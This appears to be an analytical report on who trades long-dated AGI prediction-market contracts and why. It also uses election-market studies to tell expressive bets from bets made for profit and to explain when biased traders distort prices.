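Even if one account had dominated trading, that would not explain why it traded. An account that bought $12,000 of Yes might belong to someone convinced the event would happen, a gambler who liked the odds, or someone who expected to resell at a higher price by spring. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues make the same point about elections, where buying a candidate's contract does not establish the buyer's motive or political affiliation.

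## Who takes part in multi-year AI markets, and why?

Most people in multi-year AI markets are probably either hobbyists or committed believers and skeptics. The believers and skeptics hold a strong public view on AI and trade only on that side. Employees with inside knowledge, people hedging against AI, short-term traders and AI programs probably matter less.

This ranking is an inference, because nobody appears to have surveyed the traders in any AGI contract. The evidence on hobbyists comes from a small survey of Manifold users and some anecdotes. The evidence on believers and skeptics comes from bets they have made under their own names, mostly outside the exchanges. For the other groups there are only individual cases, few of which involve a distant deadline.

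### Hobbyists

Manifold gives the clearest view of hobbyists because its play money rules out most other motives for trading. The undated blog post *Survey Results Pt. 4* reports the answers of about 150 Manifold users to questions on philosophy and AI. They volunteered for the survey, so they are probably more enthusiastic than the average user.

One question was Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. Beforehand, a machine that has never been wrong put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Of the Manifold users, 129 would take only the closed box and 13 would take both, while professional philosophers lean slightly toward taking both. Taking only the closed box is the usual answer on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, a community interested in probability and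 better reasoning that has long worried about AI. Most respondents also favored consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. That view is common in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and shares many members with the rationalists.

These answers suggest an overlap with both communities but do not measure it. One user recalled in a comment on Manifold that many of the site's first users came from LessWrong, and suggested this as a reason it has so many AI questions. The essay *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, by a well-ranked user of both Manifold and Metaculus, warns against treating Manifold as the collective mind of either community.

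The overlap may explain why Manifold's users care about AI, but they don't all agree about it. When the survey asked how serious a problem it will be to make AI systems act as people intend, most respondents took the problem seriously. Some thought the whole subject was overblown, and one had converted to Christianity to oppose the technology. Respondents who estimated the chance of catastrophe gave figures from 2% to 90%.

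The reasons people give for using Manifold have little to do with profit. The well-ranked user had kept up a streak of about 400 days, lately by spending a minute or two a day, and valued the site as "a weird form of social media". This is one person's account, but a market that ends in 2030 is no great burden to someone who uses the site this way.

No comparable survey of Metaculus users seems to exist. The nearest substitute covers volunteers who forecast 2025 AI progress in a survey by the organization AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior people who expect advanced AI fairly soon and see a high risk of AI catastrophe. If similar people forecast AGI on Metaculus, its community forecast comes from a group that leans toward expecting advanced AI soon. But AI Digest built its survey around questions that such people find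 important, so it may have attracted more of them than Metaculus does.

Evidence on hobbyists who use real money is less direct because, apart from the small sums in Polymarket's AGI contract, it covers Polymarket as a whole. Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user placed about three-quarters of their trades on a single topic, and that 24% of users traded on only one. Those who concentrated on politics typically made 13 trades in six weeks. Many users therefore seem to follow one subject and trade on it occasionally. Pew did not report on AI separately, so it is only a guess that AI has such followers.

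### What play money changes

Traders on Manifold earn points for good trades, and those points bring them rank and a record of being right. Waiting for a market to resolve means giving up points, though not interest.

In April 2026, Manifold's price for AGI before 2029 was 29%. A user who thought the true chance was 20% could buy No at 71 and value it at 80, for an expected gain of

80 / 71 − 1 ≈ 13%

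over more than two and a half years. Suppose that another user found one bet a week with an expected gain of only 2% and reinvested the points each time. In a year, that user's points would grow by a factor of about 1.02^52 ≈ 2.8. Someone who cares only about rank should therefore avoid AGI markets, for much the same reason as a trading firm. The users who stay in them presumably like the subject or want to be on record about it.

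Reputation may also be a weaker motive for people who expect AGI than for skeptics. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, agreed with a reader who could not see what money or reputation anyone would gain from having correctly predicted AGI once it had arrived. Skeptics who turn out to be right can enjoy the credit in an ordinary world, but nobody may care about forecasting records by the time believers are proved right. Believers could still get credit earlier, as AI improves and others change their minds.

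Ball wanted AI analysts to put their reputations at stake without large financial risks distracting them. When a reader asked why play money would not be enough, Ball replied that in principle it would be, but guessed that even a small payment would be a useful incentive, and acknowledged that this guess might be wrong.

### Believers and skeptics who bet in public

Some believers and skeptics are easy to identify because they bet under their own names. They usually do this through private bets, in which two people agree on a claim, a deadline and the stakes, often name a judge, and publish the terms.

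In an early example, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against a 2022 forum post that gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* lists seven milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes, and a score above 80% in every subject of a broad test called MMLU. They bet that AI would reach at most one of them by the start of 2026, and offered different odds for 2030. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, at least two years before the earlier deadline.

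By March 2025 Besiroglu was betting on rapid progress, against Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician with a reputation as a skeptic. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that were as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost similar to a human expert's. In a statement in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he now expected to lose.

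Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of current AI, has made several public challenges. The best documented is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, which range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-caliber discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

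The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, and then invited skeptics to propose bets against it, which many did. Its follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, lists the first two bets it had confirmed. In one, the skeptic Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not match the scenario's "superhuman coder" by the end of 2028. In the other, Jan Kulveit put $800 against the team's $100 that the scenario would be less accurate than an older one by the same lead writer. The post described the team as "basically giving money away to Jan".

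The largest of these bets dates from August 2026. Its terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), published on the economist Benjamin Moll's website. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within about a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win.

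The break-even chance in the table is the probability of success at which the believer would neither gain nor lose money on average. It equals the believer's stake divided by the sum of both stakes.

| Betting on fast progress | Betting against | Claim and deadline | Stakes (for / against) | Break-even chance | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven milestones by the start of 2026, or of 2030 | Up to $1,000 offered; 1:1 for 2026, 3:1 for 2030 | 50% for 2026; 75% for 2030 | Skeptics conceded in 2023 |
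| Brundage | Gary Marcus | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 / $2,000, to charity | 91% | No result reported |
| Besiroglu | Litt | AI papers as good as the best of 2025, by 2030 | 1:3, amount not published | 25% | Litt expects to lose |
| AI Futures Project | Basch | "Superhuman coder" by the end of 2028 | $100 / $100 | 50% | No result reported |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | Moll and Ho | 15% growth by the end of 2033 | $60,000 / $240,000 | 20% | No result reported |

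### What a named bet reveals

An order on Polymarket shows a price, an amount and a wallet. A named bet also shows who is on each side, how they define the event and which loopholes worry them. No exchange publishes that kind of detail about its traders' reasoning. The negotiations over the growth bet took about two days on the social network X. Moll posted about a rule that excludes a rebound from a recession, and MacAskill posted about one that counts only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

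People who bet under their own names also explain themselves when they change their minds. Barnett later called his 2022 bet really bad in hindsight and went through the milestones one by one. If an anonymous account sells its No contracts, an observer can't tell whether the owner has changed their mind or needs the money.

Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the 10:1 odds, and the arithmetic supports them. Brundage should have accepted those odds only if he put the chance of success above 91%, but Marcus's acceptance implies only that he put it below 91%. Early on, when 54 people had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If Brundage's odds reflected his real belief, he was far more confident than that crowd.

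Even the 91% is uncertain, because both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins. The result only decides who chooses the charity. The two men write that they are betting to contribute to public discussion rather than to make money. One person who accepted the 2022 offer similarly wanted to convince others that he took his own beliefs seriously. The bets are therefore good evidence that committed believers and skeptics exist, but weaker evidence of their exact probabilities. It is also unclear how to recognize an expressive bet, one made mainly to state a view, when it comes from an anonymous account.

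Private bets also make long waits easier to accept. The growth bet has no escrow, so nobody has to hand over money before the result, and the parties rely on one another's reputations. The stakes rise with inflation. Ho is risking $200,000 to win $50,000. On an exchange that paid no interest, Ho would have to deposit the whole $200,000 until early 2034. At 3.5% a year, the same money would earn

$200,000 × (1.035^7.5 − 1) ≈ $59,000

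in a savings account, more than the bet could win before the inflation adjustment. A private bet lets Ho keep the money invested in the meantime. It also gives both sides publicity on the day they announce it, seven years before anyone is paid.

This difference makes it risky to treat public bettors as typical exchange traders. The stakes in the growth bet total $300,000, almost four times what people had traded in Polymarket's AGI contract by June. The parties might bet less if they had to deposit their stakes. None of these people is known to trade the AGI contracts on Kalshi or Polymarket. Their one clear link to a prediction market is a Manifold question that Barnett created about a machine-learning score.

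### Is one camp readier to bet?

Skeptics seem more willing to make the first offer. Besides Barnett and Besiroglu's offer and Moll's, skeptics made at least three others. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, by Wadhwa and Marcus, challenged Musk over his AI predictions in 2022. Musk later predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of the following year. Marcus offered to bet against this, and his *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025* reports that an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Musk does not appear to have accepted either challenge.

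The fifth came in early 2026, when the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would remain basically normal until February 2029. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*. DeBoer chose to settle the bet with economic statistics because people can redefine "AGI" endlessly, as he explains in a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) reports that Alexander thought AGI was more likely in the early 2030s and would need time to affect the economy, so he offered to make the same bet for 2036.

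Believers clearly made the first move only once, with the AI Futures Project's open invitation, compared with five offers from skeptics. It is unclear who proposed the bets between Marcus and Brundage and between Litt and Besiroglu. Two of the skeptics' five offers involve Marcus, however, and a list of well-known bets is not a random sample. The AI Futures Project's single invitation also drew many responses. Completed bets can't show which camp is more willing to bet either, since each needs one person from each camp.

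Believers have some reason to hesitate to bet. A reader of the 2022 offer asked what there was to win if AGI arrived before 2030, since neither side would care about the bet by then. Another pointed out that a believer would risk $3,000 to win $1,000 on the 2030 terms, a 33% return after almost eight years, or less than 4% a year. Skeptics, by contrast, expect to be paid in a world where $1,000 still buys roughly what it does now, and offering a bet makes them look calm.

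People can also refuse a bet and still be sincere in their beliefs. The forum post had put the chance of very dangerous AI at a little over 30%. A reader argued that someone with that view had no reason to accept even odds, let alone 3:1. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who put AGI at 30% should have rated them much more likely. Events supported his answer, although this meant he lost the bet. He later said he was surprised that more people hadn't accepted, because anyone familiar with the tests could have seen that his predictions were poor. Only two people took the bet even though it was a bargain, which suggests that believers were not eager to bet, at least for $1,000.

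This evidence comes from private bets, so it doesn't show that skeptics outnumber believers on the exchanges. A trader who wants to buy Yes on Kalshi doesn't have to find an opponent, defend the terms or risk embarrassment. The contract may also settle on just an announcement, after which money could be as useful as before. Many believers may be happy to spend $50 on Yes even if they would never challenge a professor on X.

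Public disputes can also create markets for hobbyists. After deBoer made his offer, a Manifold user opened *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, which assumes that Alexander accepted the original terms, although the two men had not agreed on a bet. DeBoer wins only if all his conditions hold, including an unemployment rate no higher than 18%. At an unknown date, 182 traders had taken part and the price implied a 61% chance that he would win.

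### Insiders, hedgers and short-term traders

People with inside knowledge have made money from questions about technology companies. The clearest suspected case is AlphaRaccoon, a Polymarket trader who made about $1 million betting on which names would rank highest in a year of Google searches, getting 22 of 23 questions right. Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that the trader almost had to be a Google insider, though nobody has established who it is. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

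Insiders are much less likely to matter while a contract has years to run. Google compiles its own search rankings, so an employee could have seen the answer before publication, but no OpenAI employee in December 2026 can have seen an announcement planned for 2029. At most, employees know how current research is going, which may help them guess better. There are also so few orders to trade against that the possible profit is small compared with the risk of losing a well-paid job. Insiders could matter a lot in the last weeks before a deadline, when someone might know what the company was about to say. This is inference, because there is no documented case of insider trading in an AGI contract.

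A hedger uses a contract as insurance. A programmer who fears losing work to AI could buy Yes, which would pay out if AGI were announced. An investor whose shares depend on rapid AI progress could buy No. Hedgers don't mind a distant date if the contract covers the period they worry about, and they may accept an expected loss, as people do when they insure a house.

Buying these contracts as insurance is implausible for now because it takes so much money. At Kalshi's April price of 44 cents, a programmer who wanted $100,000 if OpenAI announced AGI by the end of 2029 would have to pay $44,000 up front. An order for 100,000 contracts would probably also push the price up sharply. The insurance could also fail, since AI might take the programmer's job without OpenAI announcing AGI. DeBoer's conditions on employment and income would track that loss much better.

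One private bet resembles insurance. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt agreed to pay Marcus Abramovitch $5,000 if no crash occurred by the end of 2026, and to receive $25,000 if one did. They defined a crash by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Someone in Remmelt's position accepts a likely small loss in return for a large payment if the industry collapses. No one appears to have reported using an AGI contract this way.

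Short-term traders have a simpler reason to ignore the settlement date, because they plan to close their positions before then. Some are two-sided traders, who hold positions on both sides of a contract and care more about its price than its outcome. In *p(doom)*, which paraphrases its interviews, Rufus Knuppel talks to a young man identified as Cooper, who runs a four-person trading firm. Asked what had drawn the firm to prediction markets, Cooper replied "Money." The firm earns bonuses from the platforms for meeting trading targets and profits from price differences between platforms. Cooper had no sympathy for the rationalists, who had promoted prediction markets long before they became big business.

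There is no evidence that Cooper's firm trades AI contracts, and Polymarket's AGI contract trades too little to offer much to a business with targets to meet. A smaller operator might still find it worthwhile. The two accounts behind the contract's price in June may have belonged to such traders. If so, this group has a large influence on prices for its size.

### AI agents

An AI agent here means a program that uses a language model to research questions and place trades with little supervision. It costs almost nothing to run, so it can pursue gains too small to be worth a person's time. The few dollars a week available from the spread in Polymarket's AGI contract would not interest a professional, but they might cover the running costs of a cheap agent.

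At least one such agent trades on Manifold, and its owner reports that it does well. It seems to profit mainly by reading each question's rules literally and checking dull official sources that people skip. This could be useful for AGI contracts, where the difference between claiming AGI and announcing an "AGI era" may decide the outcome. But much of the agent's advantage comes from close deadlines. If a stalled bill is still priced at a 12% chance of passing within six days, a patient reader can find the mistake and collect almost at once. There is no equivalent shortcut for an event in 2029. An agent trading real money also ties up its owner's funds for the whole term, however little it costs to run.

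Ball has suggested a different use, in which a language model reads everything an analyst has written, places hundreds of tiny bets on the analyst's behalf and updates them as the analyst's thinking changes. A reader objected that anyone could give the same public writings to their own program, so the only lasting advantage would come from private conversations. In markets for AGI contracts, a thousand of these agents could add a lot of volume without adding an independent view, because they would trade on their owners' opinions. If mostly believers used them, they would bring more believers' money into the market.

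No public record shows how many AI agents trade AGI contracts. They are probably a small group today but the one most likely to grow, because each improvement in the models makes obscure questions cheaper to research.

### When one person fits several types

These categories overlap, and people move between them. Barnett was a Manifold user and a public skeptic who later changed his mind. Besiroglu bet against rapid progress in 2022 and for it in 2025. Brundage is a confident believer who had worked at OpenAI for six years. A hobbyist may buy Yes out of curiosity, become attached to the position and defend it in the comments.

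The types therefore describe the reasons for particular trades better than they describe people. They are still useful, because traders with different reasons react differently to the same event. Suppose a new model impresses everyone and Kalshi's price for an OpenAI announcement by the end of 2029 rises from 44 to 54 cents. A short-term trader who holds Yes sells for a profit. A believer keeps the contracts, while a skeptic may buy more No because it is now cheaper. Someone holding Yes as insurance does nothing, because their job is still at risk. If interest rates then rise, a professional has another reason to leave the market, but a hobbyist with $50 in it may not notice.

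## How can an expressive bet be told apart from a bet made for profit?

A trading record rarely shows whether a particular bet was expressive, meaning made mainly to state or support a view rather than to profit. Researchers can test whether a group of traders bets this way if they know something about the traders' loyalties. In the known tests, which cover elections, politics affected people who traded little but had almost no effect on the busiest traders as a group. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test on AI contracts.

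### One trade, three explanations

Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah each buy 50 Yes contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2029, at Kalshi's April price of 44 cents. Each pays $22. Dana puts the chance at only 35%, so she expects to lose 50 × $0.09 = $4.50 on average. Her bet is expressive because she thinks that is a fair price for being on the side of people who take AGI seriously.

Eli puts the chance at 60% and expects to gain 50 × $0.16 = $8. He doesn't care whether AGI arrives, but he overrates his skill at reading benchmark results. He is sincerely overconfident, and he is betting for profit. Farah also puts the chance at 60%, because she hopes AGI will cure a relative's illness and so gives encouraging news too much weight. This is wishful thinking, since her hope has changed her belief, but she too expects to make money.

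Dana's, Eli's and Farah's orders look identical in the exchange's records. Watching what each of them does when the price rises helps only a little. Eli and Farah should stop buying at 60 cents, but Dana may have a limit too. If being on the Yes side is worth 10 cents a contract to her, she will pay up to 45 cents, just like a profit-seeker who puts the chance at 45%. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, make the same point about election markets, where a trader who enjoys owning a contract behaves just like one who is very optimistic about it.

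*Political Leanings in Web3 Betting* (Chen, El Saddik and colleagues, 2024) infers traders' politics from their bets. It scores 823 Polymarket wallets as leaning Democratic or Republican according to which presidential candidates they had bet on, with more weight for larger and more recent bets. A Democrat who bought Trump contracts for profit would therefore get a Republican score. The paper checks the scores against bets that 106 of the wallets made on the popular vote, but a profit-seeker might well back the same party in both markets. To tell whether a bet is expressive, researchers need evidence of the trader's politics from outside the market.

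### Kalshi's election traders in 2024

Crane and the economist Koleman Strumpf found such evidence in traders' home addresses. Kalshi gave them anonymized records from October 4, 2024, when it first listed election contracts, to election day on November 5. Buyers spent $338 million in that time. About 86% of the traders were men. Just over half were under 30, compared with about 20% of US citizens of voting age.

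The records don't include party membership, but they do include each trader's zip code, a US postal area. Crane and Strumpf worked out how each zip code had voted and divided its traders between the parties in the same proportions. A trader from a zip code that voted 80% for Trump counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. The partisan gap is the difference between these "Republicans" and "Democrats" in the average share of their money they put on Republican outcomes.

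Two traders might spend the same amount. One is from a zip code that voted 80% for Trump and puts 70% of the money on Republicans. The other is from a zip code that voted 20% for Trump and puts 50% on Republicans.

Republican average: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

Democratic average: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

The gap is 12 points, although the two traders differ by 20, so the method understates political differences where neighborhoods are mixed. As a check, Crane and Strumpf directly compared traders from zip codes that voted more than 75% Republican with traders from those that voted less than 25% Republican.

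| Trades per person | Share of traders | Money on Harris | Partisan gap | Difference between one-party zip codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 73% | 6.8 points | 31 points |
| 2–10 | 57% | 44% | 6.9 points | 37 points |
| 11–100 | 24% | 41% | 4.5 points | 7 points |
| More than 100 | 5% | 35% | −0.2 points | −2.5 points |

The Harris column covers the two main presidential contracts, and the last two columns cover all the markets that Crane and Strumpf could assign to a party. The negative figures in the bottom row are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

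Crane and Strumpf say the favorite-longshot bias explains the 73% at least as well as the idea that Harris supporters used their single trade like a vote, to show support. Traders with this bias pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Harris contracts cost around 40 cents for most of the period, and casual bettors may have liked the larger payout. If single-trade users had been betting to show support, those in the most Republican zip codes should have put most of their money on Republicans, but they put 47% there. Men also favored Trump in the election, yet among single-trade users, the share men put on Republicans was 11 points smaller than women's.

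The partisan gap is better evidence that politics mattered, but it doesn't prove that the bets were expressive either. Someone surrounded by Trump voters may sincerely overestimate Trump's chances, as Farah does with AGI. They may also have noticed a real local shift. Traders' choice of side matched the change in their zip code's vote between 2020 and 2024 more closely than its long-standing politics. Crane and Strumpf think this is probably because casual Trump buyers lived in places that had moved toward Trump, but their data do not rule out local knowledge.

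Whether a trader ends up in the single-trade group also depends partly on how the first bet went. A trader whose first purchase loses value may not come back, while one whose purchase gains value has more money to trade with.

### Do heavy traders leave their politics behind?

Crane and Strumpf found that traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of Kalshi's election volume, counting both purchases and sales. Their share falls to about 63% if we count only purchases that favored one party, so less active traders supplied more than a third of the new money.

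Heavy traders may show no partisan gap partly because some of them are market makers. A market maker buys what other people want to sell, so its position on a given day is weak evidence of what it believes. Crane and Strumpf therefore separated two-sided traders from one-sided ones, counting traders as two-sided if at least 10% of their money in the main presidential contracts was on the side they favored less.

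Among people with more than 100 trades, the 2,227 two-sided traders supplied about four-fifths of the volume and had no measurable partisan gap. The 6,136 one-sided traders, who bet in only one direction, had a gap of 4.8 points, or about 20 points between strongly Republican and strongly Democratic zip codes. The gap was larger, at 8.0 points, among one-sided traders with 11 to 100 trades. Frequent traders as a whole show no gap mainly because so much of their money belongs to people who trade on price changes rather than on the outcome.

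Even the 4.8 points don't show that these traders were indifferent to profit. About 60% of their purchases were on the winning side, at prices that implied a 51% chance of winning. One election isn't enough to tell whether that was skill or luck.

Crane and Strumpf list several other limits. Their study covers only the last month of one campaign. They infer traders' sex, use the politics of neighborhoods instead of individuals, and measure direction only from purchases. In their model of how traders' politics could distort a price, the money behind each belief matters more than the number of people who hold it.

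### When the exchange limits each trader to $850

Crane and Strumpf had better information on individuals from PredictIt, an exchange that allowed each trader to invest at most $850 in a contract. They knew the party registration of some traders in its 2016 market on Trump against Clinton. Registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%, a gap of 22 points, compared with 0.6 points for all Kalshi traders in 2024.

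They attribute the larger gap to the cap, which stops traders who care only about profit from growing large enough to dominate. The comparison is rough because the PredictIt gap is based on 239 registered Democrats and Republicans, covers the whole campaign and counts shares instead of dollars. Party registration also identifies a person's politics more precisely than a zip code does. Casual Kalshi traders from strongly one-party zip codes differed by even more than 22 points, so PredictIt's users may have been no more partisan than Kalshi's casual traders. But PredictIt clearly lacked the very large accounts that outweighed casual traders on Kalshi.

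A trader's loyalty does not always predict which side the trader will take. Other things being equal, donors to Clinton's campaign put 31 percentage points more of their shares on Trump. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as hedging, since a Trump contract would partly compensate a Clinton supporter if Trump won.

### Does the size of a bet reveal the motive?

People may be willing to bet a dollar on the candidate they prefer, but not several thousand. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues looked for this pattern on Polymarket by comparing large and small buyers among wallets that bought only Trump or only Harris contracts in September 2024. Large buyers were the top 5% by amount spent, at $2,788 or more, and small buyers were the bottom 5%, at $1.09 or less.

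The study then looked at what else these wallets traded in October. Large Trump buyers and large Harris buyers chose similar subjects, while small Trump and Harris buyers differed more from each other. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the difference in how many wallets traded each subject was 0.013 for large buyers and 0.061 for small ones. The difference was greater among small buyers in all six of the study's comparisons. Four of these results had statistical support in the stricter of the study's two tests, but the two based on amounts of money did not.

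This is weak evidence about expressive betting because it compares traders' other interests, not their reasons for buying Trump or Harris. Small Trump buyers may just have different hobbies from small Harris buyers. A more direct clue is that about a fifth of the September buyers (4,466 of 21,301) bought both candidates, which loyalty to one of them can't easily explain.

### Asking traders what they want

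The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, asked traders which candidates they preferred. In its 1988 market, contracts on George Bush and Michael Dukakis paid according to each candidate's share of the vote. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) report in *Wishes, expectations and actions* that, on an average active day, Bush supporters bought a net 1.12 Bush shares and sold a net 2.26 Dukakis shares. Dukakis supporters bought a net 2.01 Dukakis shares and sold a net 1.59 Bush shares.

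The paper attributes this to wishful thinking, and its best evidence comes from the televised debates. After the third debate, 78% of Bush's supporters but only 20% of Dukakis's thought Bush had won. Traders also acted on such judgments. After the first debate, those who thought Bush had won raised his share of their holdings by 4.8 percentage points, and those who thought Dukakis had won lowered it by 4.0. A purely expressive trader would not need to wait for a debate and trade on who seemed to have won. However, people can also tell a survey that their candidate won just to show support.

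Forsythe and colleagues also ran a laboratory session unrelated to politics. People traded blue and green certificates, each of which paid out if a random draw came up that color. They knew the chances were 30% for blue and 70% for green. In some rounds, everyone would also receive a $2 prize if a particular color came up. The average price of that color's certificate rose in nine of ten such rounds. Traders hedging against missing the prize would have bought the other color, and people had little apparent reason to express support for a color. The result suggests that wishes alone can move prices, though it comes from a single session.

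In the 1988 market, the 22 traders who regularly posted offers near the current price showed no statistically significant bias toward their own candidate. This is early evidence that marginal traders, whose orders set the price, are less biased than other traders, but the data on Dukakis shares support it only weakly. The two candidates' supporters differed by 2.47 Dukakis shares a day among the 22 and by 2.95 among everyone else, so the difference among the 22 was not significant mainly because the group was small. The data on Bush shares give stronger support, with a difference of 0.59 among the 22 and 2.67 among everyone else.

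### A $7 million bet on Romney

On Intrade, an exchange that has since closed, most traders in the 2012 US presidential market picked one side and stayed there. Rothschild and Sethi sorted 5,906 accounts into one group of fast arbitrageurs and five groups ranked by how strongly they favored one candidate. The largest group, which never switched between backing Obama and backing Romney, contained 87% of the accounts and did 32% of the trading. Most of its members held their typical contract until settlement.

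This behavior is compatible with betting for profit. Suppose a good poll for Obama raises the price of his contract. Traders who are optimistic about his chances may buy because they think the poll matters a lot, while pessimists may sell because they think the price has risen too far. Both groups are responding to news and prices without changing sides.

One account on Intrade lost $6.9 million betting on Romney and supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on him there. On election day, its large standing orders kept Romney's price near 30% of the full payout while Obama's price was rising on Betfair, a rival exchange. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to keep Romney's price at that level. When the trader withdrew at about 9 p.m., Obama's price on Intrade quickly jumped to match Betfair's.

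Rothschild and Sethi consider three explanations. The trader may have believed that Romney was underpriced, but betting on him was cheaper on Betfair, although harder for Americans. The trader may also have been insuring other investments. Share prices had moved with the Republican candidate's chances in 2004, but that link seemed to have broken by 2012, when stock futures fell slightly instead of rising after Obama did badly in the first debate. Rothschild and Sethi find it more plausible that the trader wanted Romney's chances to look better, to encourage donors, campaign workers and voters, but they couldn't establish the motive.

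If that explanation is right, the bet was meant to support a candidate and profit was secondary, so it was expressive even though it had a practical purpose. The account made 22,738 trades, which would have put it in Crane and Strumpf's most active group. Heavy trading therefore doesn't guarantee that someone is trading for profit.

### Four signs, applied to AI contracts

The election studies suggest four signs of expressive betting to look for in trading records. In a market that settles years from now, each sign could also come from a bet made for profit.

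| Sign | Why it suggests expression | Other explanation in a long-dated AI contract |
|---|---|---|
| A single trade | It resembles casting a vote | An investor may buy once and wait, especially if there is little news |
| One side only | A supporter won't bet against the cause | An honest forecast can stay above or below the price for years |
| No response to price | The trader pays whatever taking part costs | The trader's own estimate may have changed, or the trader wasn't watching |
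| Held to settlement | Selling would feel like giving up | Selling early requires a buyer and may incur a fee |

A bet made only for profit can show three of the four signs of an expressive bet. For example, a skeptic might have bought No on Kalshi's 2029 deadline for 56 cents in April 2026, thinking it was worth 75. Settlement was about 3.7 years away, so the expected return was about 8.2% a year before fees and interest. If the skeptic never trades again, the record will show all three signs: a single trade, on one side, held to settlement. Nobody can check the third sign until 2029 is over, unless OpenAI makes an announcement first.

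How a trader responds to price is more informative. The same skeptic should sell if No rises above 75 cents, and buying more at 85 would look expressive. But the price might have risen because new models disappointed everyone, and the skeptic's own estimate may have risen too. An observer would need to know the skeptic's estimate at the time of the trade.

Another clue that a bet wasn't made for profit is that the bettor passed up a cheaper price for the same claim, as the Romney bettor did. This would be hard to interpret in AGI markets, because Kalshi and Polymarket have different rules and some people can use only one of them. Ordinary traders also miss better prices within a single exchange. Forsythe and colleagues cite a study of Iowa's 1992 presidential market, which found that 34% of orders accepting someone else's offer could have gotten a better price at that moment.

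Carelessness and habit can produce trading records similar to those of expressive betting. Gruca and Rietz (2023), in *Peering into the Black Box*, studied 355 active traders in Iowa's 2020 presidential market and found that the same person sometimes took the best available price and sometimes didn't. They think the traders were not always paying attention. Apart from dealings with the exchange itself, 81 of the 355 did nothing but buy at prices others had posted.

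Unlike contracts on a single election, AGI contracts come with several deadlines, and a trader's positions across them can help show whether a bet is expressive. Someone who expects an announcement in 2029 might buy No on the 2028 deadline and Yes on the 2029 one. This mix is good evidence of a real forecast. Buying Yes on every deadline is little evidence of an expressive bet, since someone who sincerely expects AGI next year would do the same.

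Hopes and expectations are also more likely to differ with AI than in an election. Some people who expect AGI soon are afraid of it. Wishful thinking would push them toward No, while a desire to warn others would push them toward Yes. An Iowa-style survey could use this difference by asking traders what they hope for, what probability they give and which contracts they hold. A frightened trader who bought Yes at 44 cents but thought the chance was 35% would probably be making an expressive bet. The main alternative explanation is that the trader was buying insurance, though the sums in these contracts are mostly too small to insure much.

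There may be enough traders for such a survey. Polymarket's AGI contract had 504 in June, and Iowa's 1988 market showed a clear difference between the two camps with only 192. Learning what the traders think would be harder, because wallets are anonymous and a zip code is probably a much weaker guide to someone's view of AI than to their vote. Manifold's users often explain their views in comments, but they trade with play money, so betting just to state a view costs them almost nothing.

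## When does a one-sided group of traders distort the price?

A one-sided group distorts a price when its members' beliefs differ from other people's and too little money is available to trade against them. Both conditions plausibly hold for long-dated AI contracts, but nobody appears to have tested this. The theory below applies to any yes-or-no contract. The evidence comes from elections, football and Manifold, and none of it is specific to AI.

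### The marginal-trader hypothesis

The best-known argument that biased traders don't distort prices comes from Iowa's 1988 presidential market, which forecast the result better than opinion polls did, although its traders tended to buy their own candidate. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) explains this with the marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that marginal traders set the price even when the average trader is biased. An unbiased trader can buy Dukakis shares from Bush supporters, who value them too little, and sell them to Dukakis supporters, who value them too much. If unbiased traders do this with enough money, the other traders' loyalties don't affect the price.

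The 22 marginal traders in the Iowa market were unbiased and held about a quarter of all the money. They had invested $56 each on average, while the other 170 traders had invested $21. Their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero for everyone else.

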